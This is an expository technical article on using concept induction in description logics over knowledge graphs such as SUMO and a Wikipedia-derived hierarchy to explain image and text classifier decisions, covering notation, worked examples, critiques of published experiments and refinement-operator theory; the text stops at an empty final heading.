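# Concept induction over knowledge graphs as an explanation of classifier decisions

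## What is a concept induction explanation?

Concept induction is a machine learning task. A program receives two groups of individuals and a body of recorded knowledge about them, and it searches for a logical description that fits the members of the first group and none of the second. Researchers also call this concept learning or class expression learning. They developed it largely to help build ontologies, the formal vocabularies that set out the classes in a field such as medicine and how they relate. Since 2017, some researchers have also used it to explain why a trained classifier, usually a neural network, sorts its inputs the way it does.

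To explain a classifier's decisions, concept induction treats the inputs that the classifier puts in a given class as positive examples and the other inputs as negative examples. It then searches for a description that distinguishes the two groups, such as "contains a road", and this description serves as the explanation. The search uses a knowledge graph, which stores entities with their classes and relations so that a program can reason over them. The classifier never had this graph as input.

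### A small example

Suppose that an image classifier has processed four photographs, and that a person has listed the objects visible in each.

| Photograph | Classifier's output | Objects on record |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | kitchen | stove, table |
| p2 | kitchen | stove, window |
| n1 | not kitchen | bed, table |
| n2 | not kitchen | bed, window |

Tables and windows appear in both groups of photographs, so neither helps tell the groups apart. A stove appears in both "kitchen" photographs and in neither of the others. The explanation is therefore the class expression ∃contains.Stove, which means "things that contain at least one stove".

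A second answer, ∀contains.¬Bed, "the things that contain nothing that is a bed", fits the four photographs just as well. Often more than one answer fits. *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies* (Sarker, Xie and colleagues, 2017), which first proposed using the technique on trained networks, reports ten different expressions from a test on six warehouse photographs.

### Notation

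Description logics are a family of logics for writing down classes, relations and individuals. They underlie OWL, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard language for ontologies. Most of them are decidable fragments of first-order logic, which means that an algorithm can always settle in finite time whether a statement follows from the recorded ones. The vocabulary, as Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks (2012), in *A Description Logic Primer*, lay it out, has three kinds of names. Individual names stand for single things, such as the photograph p1 or stove1, the stove in it. Atomic classes, such as Stove, stand for sets of individuals. Roles, such as contains, stand for relations between two individuals. (Much of the literature writes "concept" for class, and OWL has "property" for role.)

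A knowledge base has two parts. The ABox holds facts about particular individuals, such as Stove(stove1) and contains(p1, stove1). The TBox holds general statements about classes, mostly of the form C ⊑ D, which means "every C is a D". A reasoner is a program that works out what follows logically from a knowledge base. If the TBox includes Stove ⊑ Appliance, the reasoner will infer that stove1 is an appliance. ∃contains.Appliance then becomes another possible explanation, although nobody tagged any photograph with "appliance".

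In *An Introduction to Description Logic*, Baader, Horrocks and colleagues compare the TBox to a database schema and the ABox to the data in it. The comparison is useful but limited, because databases and reasoners handle missing facts differently. Suppose the TBox contains ∃contains.Stove ⊑ IndoorScene, "whatever contains a stove is an indoor scene", and p1 contains a stove but is not recorded as an indoor scene. An equivalent database constraint would raise an error, whereas a reasoner would infer that p1 is an indoor scene. Krötzsch and colleagues describe confusing such constraints with axioms as a very common source of modelling mistakes.

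Operators combine atomic classes and roles into complex class expressions. Much of the work on concept induction uses the operators of ALC ("attributive language with complement"). Logicians define the exact meaning of these operators using an interpretation I, which represents one possible state of the world. It consists of a set Δ of all the things there are, a subset Aᴵ of Δ for each atomic class A, and a set rᴵ of pairs of elements of Δ for each role r. The meaning of a complex expression follows from the meanings of its parts.

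| Expression | Plain English | Set of individuals |
|---|---|---|
| A | the members of the named class A | Aᴵ |
| ⊤ | everything | Δ |
| ⊥ | nothing | ∅ |
| ¬C | whatever is not a C | Δ \ Cᴵ |
| C ⊓ D | whatever is both a C and a D | Cᴵ ∩ Dᴵ |
| C ⊔ D | whatever is a C or a D, or both | Cᴵ ∪ Dᴵ |
| ∃r.C | whatever has an r-link to at least one C | {x : some y has (x, y) ∈ rᴵ and y ∈ Cᴵ} |
| ∀r.C | whatever has r-links to Cs only, or no r-links | {x : every y with (x, y) ∈ rᴵ is in Cᴵ} |

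The last row confuses people. A photograph of a blank wall, with no objects in it, falls under both ∀contains.¬Bed and ∀contains.Bed.

The placement of brackets also affects what an expression means. In Michalski's trains, a classic puzzle in symbolic machine learning, the learner has to tell positive from negative drawn trains by their cars. Lehmann and Hitzler (2009), in *Concept learning in description logics using refinement operators*, report that ∃hasCar.Closed covers all the positive trains but also two negative ones, and that ∃hasCar.(Closed ⊓ Short) excludes those two. The second expression requires a single car that is both closed and short. ∃hasCar.Closed ⊓ ∃hasCar.Short would also cover a train with one long closed car and one short open car. A flat list of tags for each train cannot express this difference, which is much of the reason for using a logic with roles.

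Reasoning gets harder as a logic includes more operators. In EL, a smaller logic that keeps only ⊓, ∃ and ⊤, the standard reasoning tasks take at most polynomial time. Krötzsch and colleagues note that these tasks take exponential time in the worst case for ALC.

### The formal problem

Write K for the knowledge base, P for the set of positive examples and N for the set of negative ones. K entails C(a), in symbols K ⊨ C(a), if the individual a belongs to C in every interpretation that makes all the statements in K true. Sarker and Hitzler (2018), in *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics*, define concept induction as the search for a class expression C such that

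K ⊨ C(a) for every a in P, and K ⊭ C(b) for every b in N.

An expression C covers an individual when the knowledge base entails that the individual belongs to C. A solution covers every positive example in P and no negative example in N. The condition on negative examples is weaker, since the knowledge base must not entail that they belong to C but does not have to rule it out.

Lehmann and Hitzler state the same problem as one of finding a definition. They add a new class name, Target, defined by Target ≡ C, and require that Target(a) follow for the positive examples and for none of the negative ones. Target may not occur inside C, which excludes circular definitions. They also prefer short expressions, and measure length by counting class names, role names, quantifiers and connectives, so ∃contains.Stove has length 3 and the train expression has length 5. On a benchmark about moral reasoning,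 an older learner called YinYang produced expressions that averaged 69 symbols, which is too long for an explanation even when the expression is correct. Lehmann and Hitzler's own learner used 8 and was also far more accurate on held-out cases (97.8% against 50%).

Perfect separation is often impossible. Add to the four photographs a fifth, n3, which shows the window of an appliance shop and which the classifier labels "not kitchen". Now ∃contains.Stove covers a negative example. Learners therefore settle for approximate solutions and rank them by a score, commonly coverage accuracy, the share of examples that the expression places on the right side:

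coverage accuracy = (positives covered + negatives not covered) / all examples.

With the fifth photograph, ∃contains.Stove scores (2 + 2) / 5 = 0.8. Other scores are also used. *Semantics-Aware Caching for Concept Learning* (Kamdem Teyou, Demir and Ngonga Ngomo, 2026) lists precision, recall and the F1-score alongside accuracy. *Explainable Benchmarking through the Lense of Concept Learning* (Zhang, Röder and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form, a quality function that assigns each expression a number between 0 and 1. Accuracy can mislead when the groups differ in size. With ninety positive examples and ten negative ones, ⊤ scores 0.9 even though it covers every example and therefore explains nothing.

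### Open-world and closed-world reading

The ABox in the kitchen example lists a stove and a table for p1 but does not state that p1 shows nothing else. Description logics and OWL follow the open-world assumption, under which a missing fact is unknown. Since p1 could contain an unrecorded bed, K does not entail that p1 falls under ∀contains.¬Bed, and the second explanation from the example fails. Under the closed-world assumption, anything the knowledge base neither states nor implies counts as false, so the same expression covers p1 and p2.

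Lehmann and Hitzler encountered this problem with ∀hasChild.Male, "has only male children", which a learner can hardly ever reach under the open-world reading because there could always be another child. Their program DL-Learner has an approximate reasoner that uses a form of closed-world reasoning and also runs much faster. Two of the ten expressions in the 2017 warehouse test were ∀contains.¬Floor and ∀contains.¬Ceiling. Each image was described only by a list of objects, so these expressions hold of the positive images only if unlisted objects count as absent.

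Under the closed-world reading, the learner treats any object the annotator missed as absent. If the annotator missed a bed in p2, the learner will still offer "contains no bed". The open-world definition only partly prevents such errors, because it accepts a negative example as long as its membership in the concept does not follow from the recorded facts. An overlooked stove in n1 therefore goes unnoticed under either reading.

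The reasoning method also affects the score. Sarker and Hitzler computed coverage accuracy twice, once by looking up recorded class memberships and once with a full reasoner. On the moral reasoning benchmark, solutions that scored 1.000 by lookup averaged 0.785 with the reasoner. They suspect the difference comes from the many "or" statements in that ontology, which a lookup handles badly. An accuracy figure for an induced expression is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

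### Where the method came from

Sarker and colleagues place their 2017 proposal in the tradition of rule extraction, which turns a trained neural network into a set of if-then rules. Those rules were propositional, meaning that they combined true-or-false statements and could not express relations between things, and the rule sets often grew too large for people to follow. The learning set-up, with positive and negative examples and background knowledge, comes from inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning whose hypotheses are logic programs. Researchers had tried learning in description logics since the early 1990s. Lehmann and Hitzler applied the search techniques of inductive logic programming to this task to help build ontologies, since many knowledge bases had plenty of facts about individuals but few worked-out class definitions. The 2017 paper combined rule extraction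 with learning in description logics. It replaced propositional rules with class expressions and drew its background knowledge from a large public ontology, on the hypothesis that a superclass such as "tree" for oak and maple would make explanations more concise. Later work moved from explaining a network's outputs to explaining its internal units. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, describe a series of studies in which the positive examples are the images that strongly activate one hidden neuron.

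### How it differs from other kinds of explanation

Heat maps are the most familiar explanation of an image classifier's decisions. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, highlights the regions of an image that contributed to a prediction. Dalal and colleagues object that such maps show which regions a model relies on but not what it has learned to represent. The highlight in photograph p1 might fall on the stove, and the viewer would still have to guess whether the shape, the steel surface or the pots on top made the difference. The expression ∃contains.Stove names a specific concept, but it is weaker evidence about what happened inside the network. A heat map is computed from the network's activations and gradients, whereas the expression is derived from a list of objects that a person or another program supplied, and it shows only that the network's outputs agree with that list.

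Other methods explain one decision at a time, and some offer guarantees. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) starts from a class formula, a logical formula for all the instances that the classifier assigns to a class, and derives from it the "sufficient reasons" for a single decision. As long as one of those reasons holds, the decision stays the same whatever else changes in the instance. An induced expression has no such guarantee. If the stove in p1 is painted out, the classifier may well still answer "kitchen".

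The expression describes a pattern over many decisions. Zhang and colleagues use such expressions to describe question-answering systems. They split a benchmark into the questions a system answered well and those it did not. Their running example of a result is ∃hasIriAnswer.Place, which they translate as the system being able to answer questions that have places as answers. A developer can act on this pattern, which would be hard to see in any single answer.

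Concept induction can also produce a classifier that is interpretable by design. This use is easy to confuse with explaining an existing classifier because the algorithm is the same. *NIR* (2026), a paper on finding the members of a class quickly, presents class expression learning as a way to classify the nodes of a knowledge graph explainably, with the learned expression itself as the model. Lehmann and Hitzler similarly learned a definition of carcinogenic compounds from chemical structures and laboratory assays. Under cross-validation, it predicted correctly in 67.7% of cases, and its errors were about the chemistry of the compounds rather than about another classifier's decisions.

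When concept induction is used to explain a trained network, the labels come from the network, which still makes the decisions, and the expression has to match the network's mistakes as well as its successes. If the network classifies a laundry room as a kitchen, the laundry room belongs in P. An expression that excluded it would describe the network less accurately, even though it would describe kitchens better. The relevant measure is therefore fidelity, the share of inputs on which the expression correctly predicts the network's output, preferably calculated on inputs the learner has not seen.

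## How do a classifier's inputs and decisions become examples in a knowledge graph?

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixels and puts out the name of a class. A concept learner works on individuals, classes and roles, so somebody has to describe each input in those terms before the search can start. The learner then has only that description to go on. Preparing it takes five steps:

1. Choose the positive examples P and the negative examples N by the classifier's output.
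2. Obtain annotations for each input, such as a list of the objects visible in a photograph.
3. Match each annotation to a class in the background knowledge.
4. Create an individual for every input and every object, and state the class of each object.
5. Link each input to its objects with a role such as contains.

In 2017 Sarker and colleagues went through these steps with six photographs, few enough that a reader can check the result by eye.

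### Six photographs of warehouses

The photographs came from ADE20K, a public collection of about 20,000 pictures in which people have named the type of scene and marked the objects. Three pictures labelled "outdoor warehouse" formed P, and three labelled "indoor warehouse" formed N. Sarker and colleagues used these labels in place of a network's outputs, so the test shows that the procedure runs, but not how well it works when a network misclassifies pictures.

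ADE20K records a good deal about each object. According to *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (2023), it has 707,868 objects with outlines and depth order, and with their definitions and positions in WordNet, a lexical database that groups words by meaning and orders the groups from general to specific. The 2017 test used only the presence or absence of an object. It also used only those objects that had an easy counterpart in the background knowledge, which left these lists:

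| Photograph | Scene label | Objects kept |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | outdoor warehouse | road, window, door, wheel, sidewalk, truck, box, building |
| p2 | outdoor warehouse | tree, road, window, timber, building, lumber |
| p3 | outdoor warehouse | hand, sidewalk, clock, steps, door, face, building, window, road |
| n1 | indoor warehouse | shelf, ceiling, floor |
| n2 | indoor warehouse | box, floor, wall, ceiling, product |
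| n3 | indoor warehouse | ceiling, wall, shelf, floor, product |

The background knowledge was the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO), a general-purpose ontology of about 25,000 common terms. Sarker and colleagues matched each object name to an existing SUMO class or created a new class and inserted it where they thought it belonged. Inserting a class by hand lets the experimenter influence the outcome somewhat, because its position determines its superclasses, and every superclass is a possible explanation.

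Photograph p1 and each of its objects (road1, window1, truck1 and so on) then became individuals. The ABox received the facts Road(road1), Window(window1), Truck(truck1), contains(p1, road1), contains(p1, window1) and contains(p1, truck1). The road in p2 became a separate individual, road2. If all the photographs shared the same road individual, any further fact about the road in one photograph, such as that a truck blocks it, would also apply to the road in the others.

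This graph looks like a set of stars, each with a photograph at the centre and its objects around it. No role connects one object to another, so the learner can find "contains a box and a shelf" but cannot express "contains a box that stands on a shelf", even where that distinguishes the two groups. The train puzzle gave the learner more information, since every car had several properties of its own.

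### The ten expressions

DL-Learner returned ten expressions for the six photographs. They fall into three groups by where their class names come from.

| Expressions | Origin of the class name |
|---|---|
| ∃contains.Road, ∃contains.Window, ∃contains.Building | the object lists of the positive photographs |
| ∃contains.Roadway, ∃contains.LandTransitway, ∃contains.Transitway, ∃contains.LandArea, ∃contains.SelfConnectedObject | broader SUMO classes that a road falls under |
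| ∀contains.¬Floor, ∀contains.¬Ceiling | the object lists of the negative photographs |

The first and last groups match the lists. Roads, windows and buildings occur in all three positive photographs and in none of the negative ones. Doors and sidewalks would not work because p2 has neither. Every negative photograph has a floor and a ceiling, but only two have a wall, so "contains no wall" would also cover n1.

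Sarker and colleagues find the second group the most interesting because its class names appear in no annotation, so the learner could only have obtained them from SUMO. They concede that SelfConnectedObject looks odd. SUMO defines it as any object that does not consist of two or more disconnected parts, and Road is one of its subclasses. Boxes and shelves also fit this definition, so a person who read it and then looked at the photographs would conclude that the explanation is wrong. The expression separates the photographs only if SUMO does not place the boxes, shelves, walls and floors of the negative pictures under SelfConnectedObject.

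Road, window and building always occur together in the six photographs, so it is impossible to tell from them which one matters. The negative examples limit the explanation further. Sarker and colleagues took them from indoor warehouses for simplicity, so the learner could only contrast outdoors with indoors. An ordinary street with houses would satisfy all ten expressions. Learning what distinguishes an outdoor warehouse from other outdoor scenes would require including some of those scenes in N.

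### Four further tests

The same paper reports four more tests with slightly larger groups, and gives one example expression for each.

| Positive examples | Negative examples | Expression |
|---|---|---|
| 4 workrooms | 8 warehouses | ∃contains.(DurableGood ⊓ ¬ForestProduct) |
| 8 warehouses | 4 workrooms | ∀contains.(¬Furniture ⊓ ¬IndustrialSupply) |
| 8 markets | 8 warehouses, 4 workrooms | ∃contains.SentientAgent |
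| 4 mountains | 8 warehouses, 4 workrooms | ∃contains.BodyOfWater |

In SUMO, durable goods include furniture, machinery and appliances, which are all things you would expect in a workroom. One of the outdoor warehouses shows timber. If timber also counts as a durable good, ∃contains.DurableGood alone would cover that warehouse, which is presumably why the first expression needs its second half.

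BodyOfWater appears in the expression because all four mountain photographs happen to show a river or a lake. Sarker and colleagues suggest that a person who reads this expression could anticipate errors, since water is not a reliable sign of a mountain. This is a fair use of an explanation if the classifier does rely on water, but the test gives little reason to think so. The only contrasting photographs were of warehouses and workrooms, so almost anything found in open country would have separated the groups. Adding a few photographs of lakes in flat country to N would have ruled the expression out.

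### When a fact is missing

People appear in all eight market photographs, and the learner returned ∃contains.SentientAgent. One of the warehouse photographs also shows a man driving a forklift, but its annotations include neither "man" nor "person". The expression therefore had a coverage accuracy of 20/20, which would have been 19/20 if the annotations had included either word.

Sarker and colleagues present this as an opportunity. A human monitor who asked for the reasons behind a classification might notice that the software had missed the man, and could correct the decision. This makes sense for a system that classifies scenes from a list of detected objects. A network that classifies from pixels has the man in its input whether or not anyone annotated him. If it still labelled the picture "warehouse", then a person in the picture is not enough to make it output "market". Adding the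 missing annotation would not change the network's decision and would count against the explanation.

An omission in a positive example has the opposite effect. If the annotator had overlooked the road in p2, ∃contains.Road would have scored 5/6 and ranked below the expressions for windows and buildings, even with the same photograph and classifier. Missing annotations can therefore raise the score of a wrong expression or lower that of a right one, and a reader cannot tell which has happened from the score alone.

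Expressions about absence are the most exposed. Like "contains no bed" in the kitchen example, ∀contains.¬Floor does not follow from the recorded facts under the open-world reading. Two additions to the knowledge base would make it follow for p1. One is a statement that p1 contains nothing outside the listed classes:

(∀contains.(Road ⊔ Window ⊔ Door ⊔ Wheel ⊔ Sidewalk ⊔ Truck ⊔ Box ⊔ Building))(p1).

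The other addition is a set of axioms that keep each of these classes separate from Floor, such as Road ⊓ Floor ⊑ ⊥, meaning "nothing is both a road and a floor". Without them, the reasoner cannot rule out that road1 is also a floor. A closed-world reading makes both additions implicitly for every photograph and every class. The first addition is almost certainly false of a real photograph of a warehouse yard. It is even more likely to be false here because the experimenters had set aside objects that did not map easily to SUMO. An object may therefore count as absent because it was not there, because the annotator missed it, or because the ontology had no convenient class for it.

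The same problem affects ¬ForestProduct, although the full expression begins with ∃. A workroom satisfies that expression only if it contains some durable good known not to be a forest product. Recording Desk(desk1) is not enough unless the ontology also has an axiom that no desk is a forest product, or the learner treats the missing fact as false.

### When a fact is in the wrong place

Complete annotations can still produce a strange explanation if the hierarchy does not match ordinary usage. In the test with warehouses as positive examples, DL-Learner had to add "and no industrial supply" (a SUMO class that includes machinery) to "contains no furniture", even though the workrooms it had to exclude have furniture. Sarker and colleagues trace this to SUMO, where Shelf is not a subclass of Furniture. A workroom whose only furniture is a shelf would count as unfurnished, and the shorter expression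 would wrongly cover it.

Moving Shelf under Furniture might not have helped, however, because two of the three indoor warehouses in the first test also have shelves. If those photographs were among the eight warehouses here, the move would have made "contains no furniture" false of them. The learner would then have had to find a different expression, even though the photographs and their labels had not changed. An induced expression therefore depends on how the ontology defines its classes as well as on the data, and a reader who does not know that shelves fall outside Furniture will misread "contains no furniture".

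### From SUMO to Wikipedia

SUMO's size also limits which terms an explanation can include, and placing missing terms by hand is impractical for thousands of object names. Sarker, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) therefore built a much larger hierarchy from the categories of the English Wikipedia in *Wikipedia Knowledge Graph for Explainable AI*. Each article title becomes an individual, each category a class, and each subcategory a subclass. For example, the article on Albert Einstein yields an individual that belongs to the classes German Nobel laureates and American inventors, and American inventors is a subclass of Inventors by nationality. Membership and subclass are the only relations in the graph.

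A program that built the graph by following links page by page from Wikipedia's top category took roughly five days. Downloading Wikipedia's published database and querying its page and category-link tables took about an hour. A numerical code in the page table distinguishes articles from categories, so administrative pages could be skipped.

Wikipedia's volunteers did not design its categories as a logical hierarchy, and some categories form loops. In DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia, "1949 establishments in India" and "1949 establishments in Asia" are each listed as a broader category of the other. Reading both links as subclass statements (C ⊑ D and D ⊑ C) makes the two classes equal, so a company founded in Japan in 1949 would also count as established in India. *Towards Human-Compatible XAI* (Widmer, Sarker and colleagues, 2022) points out that such loops would make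 parts of the hierarchy collapse.

To remove the loops, Sarker and colleagues visited the categories level by level from the top, a procedure known as breadth-first search. In their example, the search starts at A and finds its subcategories B and D, then finds E under B. When it reaches E and finds A listed as a subcategory, it discards that link, because A already stands above E. The procedure is simple and always yields a hierarchy without loops, at a price that their own counts make visible:

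| | SUMO | Wikipedia with loops | Wikipedia without loops | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 4,558 | 1,901,708 | 1,860,342 | 2.2% |
| Individuals | 86,475 | 6,145,050 | 6,079,748 | 1.1% |
| Membership facts | 167,381 | 57,335,031 | 27,991,282 | 51% |
| Subclass statements | 5,330 | 5,962,463 | 3,973,845 | 33% |

The paper reports losing 0.02% of classes, 0.01% of individuals and 0.5% of membership facts. These figures are fractions with a percent sign added by mistake, so the true losses are 2%, 1% and 50%. Losing half of the membership facts is surprising, because a statement such as "Einstein is an American inventor" cannot be part of a loop between classes.

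Sarker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there is little or no loss of information. They found 22 classes with exactly the same name in SUMO, DBpedia's schema and the loop-free Wikipedia graph, and compared their superclasses. Beer, for example, falls under AlcoholicBeverage in SUMO, under Beverage and Food in DBpedia, and under Food and drink in Wikipedia. The comparison shows that the surviving links are mostly sensible for 22 common words, but it does not measure how many good links the procedure removed.

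A deeper problem is that many Wikipedia categories name topics rather than classes of things. "German inventors" has the parent category "Science and technology in Germany", which is a reasonable way to organise an encyclopedia, but read as a subclass statement it means that every German inventor is an instance of "Science and technology in Germany". Sarker and colleagues acknowledge that this looks odd and attribute it to the messy nature of Wikipedia. Similarly, Building falls under both Construction and Society, and Fish has 114 direct parents. A learner using this graph can return ∃contains.Society for a photograph of a house, which follows from the graph but gives the reader no reliable information about the photograph.

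### Does the larger graph separate examples better?

The 2020 paper reruns the five 2017 tests with all the relevant training images from ADE20K. This time the learner is ECII, which Sarker and Hitzler built to avoid DL-Learner's long running times. For each test, the paper reports the average coverage accuracy of the 84 to 286 expressions that ECII returned. For comparison, the last column below adds the better score of the two empty explanations, ⊤ ("everything") and ⊥ ("nothing"), which depends only on the group sizes.

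| Positive vs. negative examples | Size of P and N | Wikipedia | SUMO | ⊤ or ⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market vs. workroom and warehouse | 37 and 59 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Mountain vs. market and workroom | 85 and 96 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Outdoor vs. indoor warehouse | 3 and 52 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Warehouse vs. workroom | 55 and 4 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Workroom vs. warehouse | 4 and 55 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

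The Wikipedia graph does at least as well as SUMO in every row, and Sarker and colleagues take this as evidence that it is the better source of explanations. This result looks much weaker next to the last column. In three of the five tests, the average expression from either graph does no better than an expression without content, and for warehouses against workrooms it does far worse. The averages also cover a long list of expressions, so they are a poor guide to the top one, which is the one a person would read. The tests do show that a learner can run on a hierarchy of this size, and that nobody had to place the object names in it by hand.

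### Matching labels to classes

With about two million classes available, the matching has to be automatic. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, match names by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. They require a distance of 0, so the two names must be identical. For example, an ADE20K image with "door" among its objects connects to the Wikipedia class "door". They leave the scene label out of the graph, so the learner cannot use the label "kitchen" to explain why an image counts as a kitchen.

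Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, apply the same rule to SUN2012, another collection of annotated scenes. They write an ontology for each image containing only its annotated objects, then use ECII to merge these with the Wikipedia hierarchy. The software page for *ECII* lists functions for creating and combining ontologies, and one for reducing an ontology to the entities of interest.

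Exact matching is easy to automate and check, but it misses classes whose names differ even slightly. For example, it doesn't match SUMO's class Sport with Wikipedia's Sports. Allowing an edit distance of 1 would fix this, but it would also match "road" with "toad". Naming differences help explain why so few classes matched across the three graphs. Another reason is that DBpedia's schema has only 1,183 classes.

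Identical strings can also have different meanings. Sound, one of the 22 matches, is a body of water in SUMO, a document or work in DBpedia, and something related to consciousness and mind in Wikipedia. Painting is an act of colouring or covering a surface in SUMO and an artwork in DBpedia. If an object takes its superclasses from the wrong sense, the error spreads to every broader expression the learner tries. ADE20K's WordNet definitions could settle which sense an annotator meant, but string matching doesn't use them.

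A label may also match nothing. For example, Sen Sarma and colleagues report the expression "brocoli, cheese". If the misspelling comes from the annotations, "brocoli" almost certainly matched no Wikipedia category and stayed in the merged graph as a class of its own. Such a class has no superclasses, so the learner can use the word but can't combine it with carrots and peas under "vegetable".

Widmer and colleagues instead connected ADE20K's object labels to the same hierarchy using DBpedia Spotlight, a program that links words to DBpedia entries. Most of these entries correspond to a Wikipedia page, and that page's categories serve as the classes. An object label therefore doesn't have to match a category name, which removes the problem with plurals. However, the program now selects each label's meaning, and a label such as "sound" comes with no surrounding sentence from which to infer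 the right one.

### Inputs that nobody has annotated

All these experiments on scenes depend on people having annotated the objects in the images. ADE20K and SUN2012 are unusual in having such annotations, and Dalal and colleagues note that explicit concept annotations are expensive to acquire. Most users of a classifier will have its inputs and outputs but no list of the objects in each input.

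Sarker and colleagues anticipated in 2017 that object recognition software might produce the lists. The explanation then depends on a second network. If the detector tends to miss people in dim light, the knowledge base will contain many cases like the man on the forklift. These cases will cluster in particular kinds of scene, where the learner can mistake them for a pattern. Vision-language models, which describe images in words, could supply a much wider vocabulary. In their 2026 study of agricultural images, Dalal and colleagues object to neuron labels from such models, arguing that the labels inherit the model's opacity. This objection is weaker when the model only lists objects, because a person can check the list against the photograph and correct it before the search begins. Dalal and colleagues avoid object names by building the graph from computed measurements of texture, edges and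 similar properties.

Text needs less preparation, because the words of the input can serve as its annotations. *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a tutorial from Kansas State University by Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues, extends the method to a text classifier. It maps words and phrases to WordNet's groups of synonyms and uses WordNet's broader groups in place of the Wikipedia categories. No annotator can overlook a word, but a person or program still has to choose the right sense when a word has several.

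## How does a learner search for an expression that fits the examples?

Once the inputs and their objects are in the knowledge graph, the learner needs an expression that covers P and leaves out N. It cannot try every candidate, because ALC allows expressions of any length and there are infinitely many. Even among short expressions, SUMO's 4,558 classes give about 10.4 million of the form ∃contains.(A ⊓ B). Kouagou (2022) notes that the number of expressions a learner explores can reach the millions on complex problems. Most learners therefore order the expressions by generality and explore only the parts that look promising.

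### Moving from general to specific

An expression C subsumes an expression D if D ⊑ C, so ∃contains.Appliance subsumes ∃contains.Stove when the TBox includes Stove ⊑ Appliance. A refinement operator, written ρ, is a rule that takes an expression C and returns a set of other expressions. A downward operator returns only specialisations of C, which are expressions that C subsumes, while an upward operator returns only generalisations, which are expressions that subsume C.

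Making an expression more specific never adds to the examples it covers. If ∃contains.Appliance misses one of the "kitchen" photographs, ∃contains.Stove and every other specialisation miss it too, so the learner can drop the whole branch after testing a single expression. The learner has no reason to drop a branch just because the expression covers a negative example, since a later specialisation may still exclude that example.

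Top-down search starts at ⊤, which covers every example, and specialises it until it excludes the negative examples. Bottom-up search starts from detailed descriptions of the positive examples and generalises them. YinYang, the older learner with the 69-symbol answers, starts from the most specific expression that describes an example. Such an expression does not always exist in ALC, so YinYang must approximate it, and Lehmann and Hitzler give this as one reason its results are long. Their own learner searches top-down.

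### What an operator can and cannot do

Lehmann and Hitzler studied which useful properties a refinement operator can have at the same time. For a downward operator, the properties are these:

| Property | Definition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | ρ(C) is a finite set for every C | a single step never finishes |
| Proper | nothing in ρ(C) is equivalent to C | a step rewrites the expression without changing its meaning |
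| Complete | if D is strictly more specific than C, repeated steps from C reach D or an equivalent of it | the search misses a solution that exists |
| Weakly complete | the same, but only for steps that start from ⊤ | a search from ⊤ misses a solution |
| Non-redundant | no two routes lead to the same expression, ignoring the order of parts joined by ⊓ or ⊔ | the learner explores the same branch twice |

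An ideal operator is finite, proper and complete. Lehmann and Hitzler prove that no such operator exists for ALC or for the more expressive logics behind OWL and OWL 2.

Their proof looks at the first step down from ⊤. A finite operator returns finitely many expressions there, so some number n is larger than the number of roles nested inside any of them. Now take the expression

¬∃rⁿ.⊤ ⊔ ∃rⁿ⁺¹.⊤,

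where ∃rⁿ stands for n nested copies of ∃r. With hasChild as the role and n = 2, it means "has no grandchildren, or has great-grandchildren". Only people whose line of descent stops exactly at their grandchildren fall outside it. An expression with fewer than n nested roles cannot detect whether a line stops at step n, and Lehmann and Hitzler show that the only such expression general enough to subsume this one is ⊤ itself, or something equivalent to it. A proper operator never returns an equivalent of ⊤ from ⊤. None of the first refinements therefore subsumes the target, and no chain of downward steps can reach it. The operator is incomplete.

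The full result lists every combination that some operator achieves and to which no further property can be added:

| Achievable together | Given up |
|---|---|
| complete, finite | proper, non-redundant |
| complete, proper | finite, non-redundant |
| weakly complete, non-redundant, finite | complete, proper |
| weakly complete, non-redundant, proper | complete, finite |
| non-redundant, finite, proper | complete, weakly complete |

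The result assumes that the operator can reach only finitely many ways of writing ⊥ from any one expression, which rules out some artificial constructions.

A combination of properties can be achievable but useless. An operator that maps every expression to ⊥ is finite, proper and non-redundant, but it never finds a solution. An operator that returns all specialisations of C at once is complete and proper, but it gives the search no structure. The theorem shows which properties cannot be combined, so a designer must choose to give up properties whose absence a program can compensate for.

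Lehmann and Hitzler keep completeness and properness. An incomplete operator might never reach the answer, however long the program runs. They handle infinite sets of refinements by generating only those up to a length limit, which the program raises as needed. They handle redundancy by checking whether the search tree already contains an expression. For example, the program can reach Closed ⊓ Short by adding either class first, so it sorts the parts into a fixed order before checking. In their experiments, this check typically took about 1% of the running time.

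### How DL-Learner refines an expression

From ⊤, the operator in DL-Learner moves to ⊥ or to one or more simple building blocks joined by "or". The blocks are the broadest class names, the negations of the narrowest class names, and ∃r.⊤ and ∀r.⊤ for the broadest roles. After that, each step makes one small change:

- It replaces a class with a direct subclass, such as Appliance with Stove.
- It replaces a negated class with the negation of a direct superclass, such as ¬Stove with ¬Appliance. This is a specialisation because fewer things are "not an appliance" than "not a stove".
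- It replaces a role with a more specific role.
- It adds a further condition with ⊓.

These steps can apply to part of an expression or to the whole. Because the operator moves down the class hierarchy, one failed test of ∃contains.Appliance also rules out the expressions for stoves, ovens and refrigerators. The operator also uses the ontology's information about roles. If hasAtom applies only to chemical compounds, and no compound is a person, the operator never builds an expression about a person's atoms.

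Some of these steps produce an expression with the same meaning as the one before. For example, ∃hasCar.⊤ ⊔ ∀hasCar.Closed ("has a car, or has only closed cars") covers everything, since a thing without cars satisfies the second half. The next step could lead to ∃hasCar.Short ⊔ ∀hasCar.Closed, which excludes some things, so a program that discarded the first expression would miss the second. DL-Learner therefore keeps refining through equivalent expressions until it reaches one with a different meaning. This always ends for a given length limit, because no step shortens an expression and only finitely many steps in a row can leave its length unchanged.

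### The search itself

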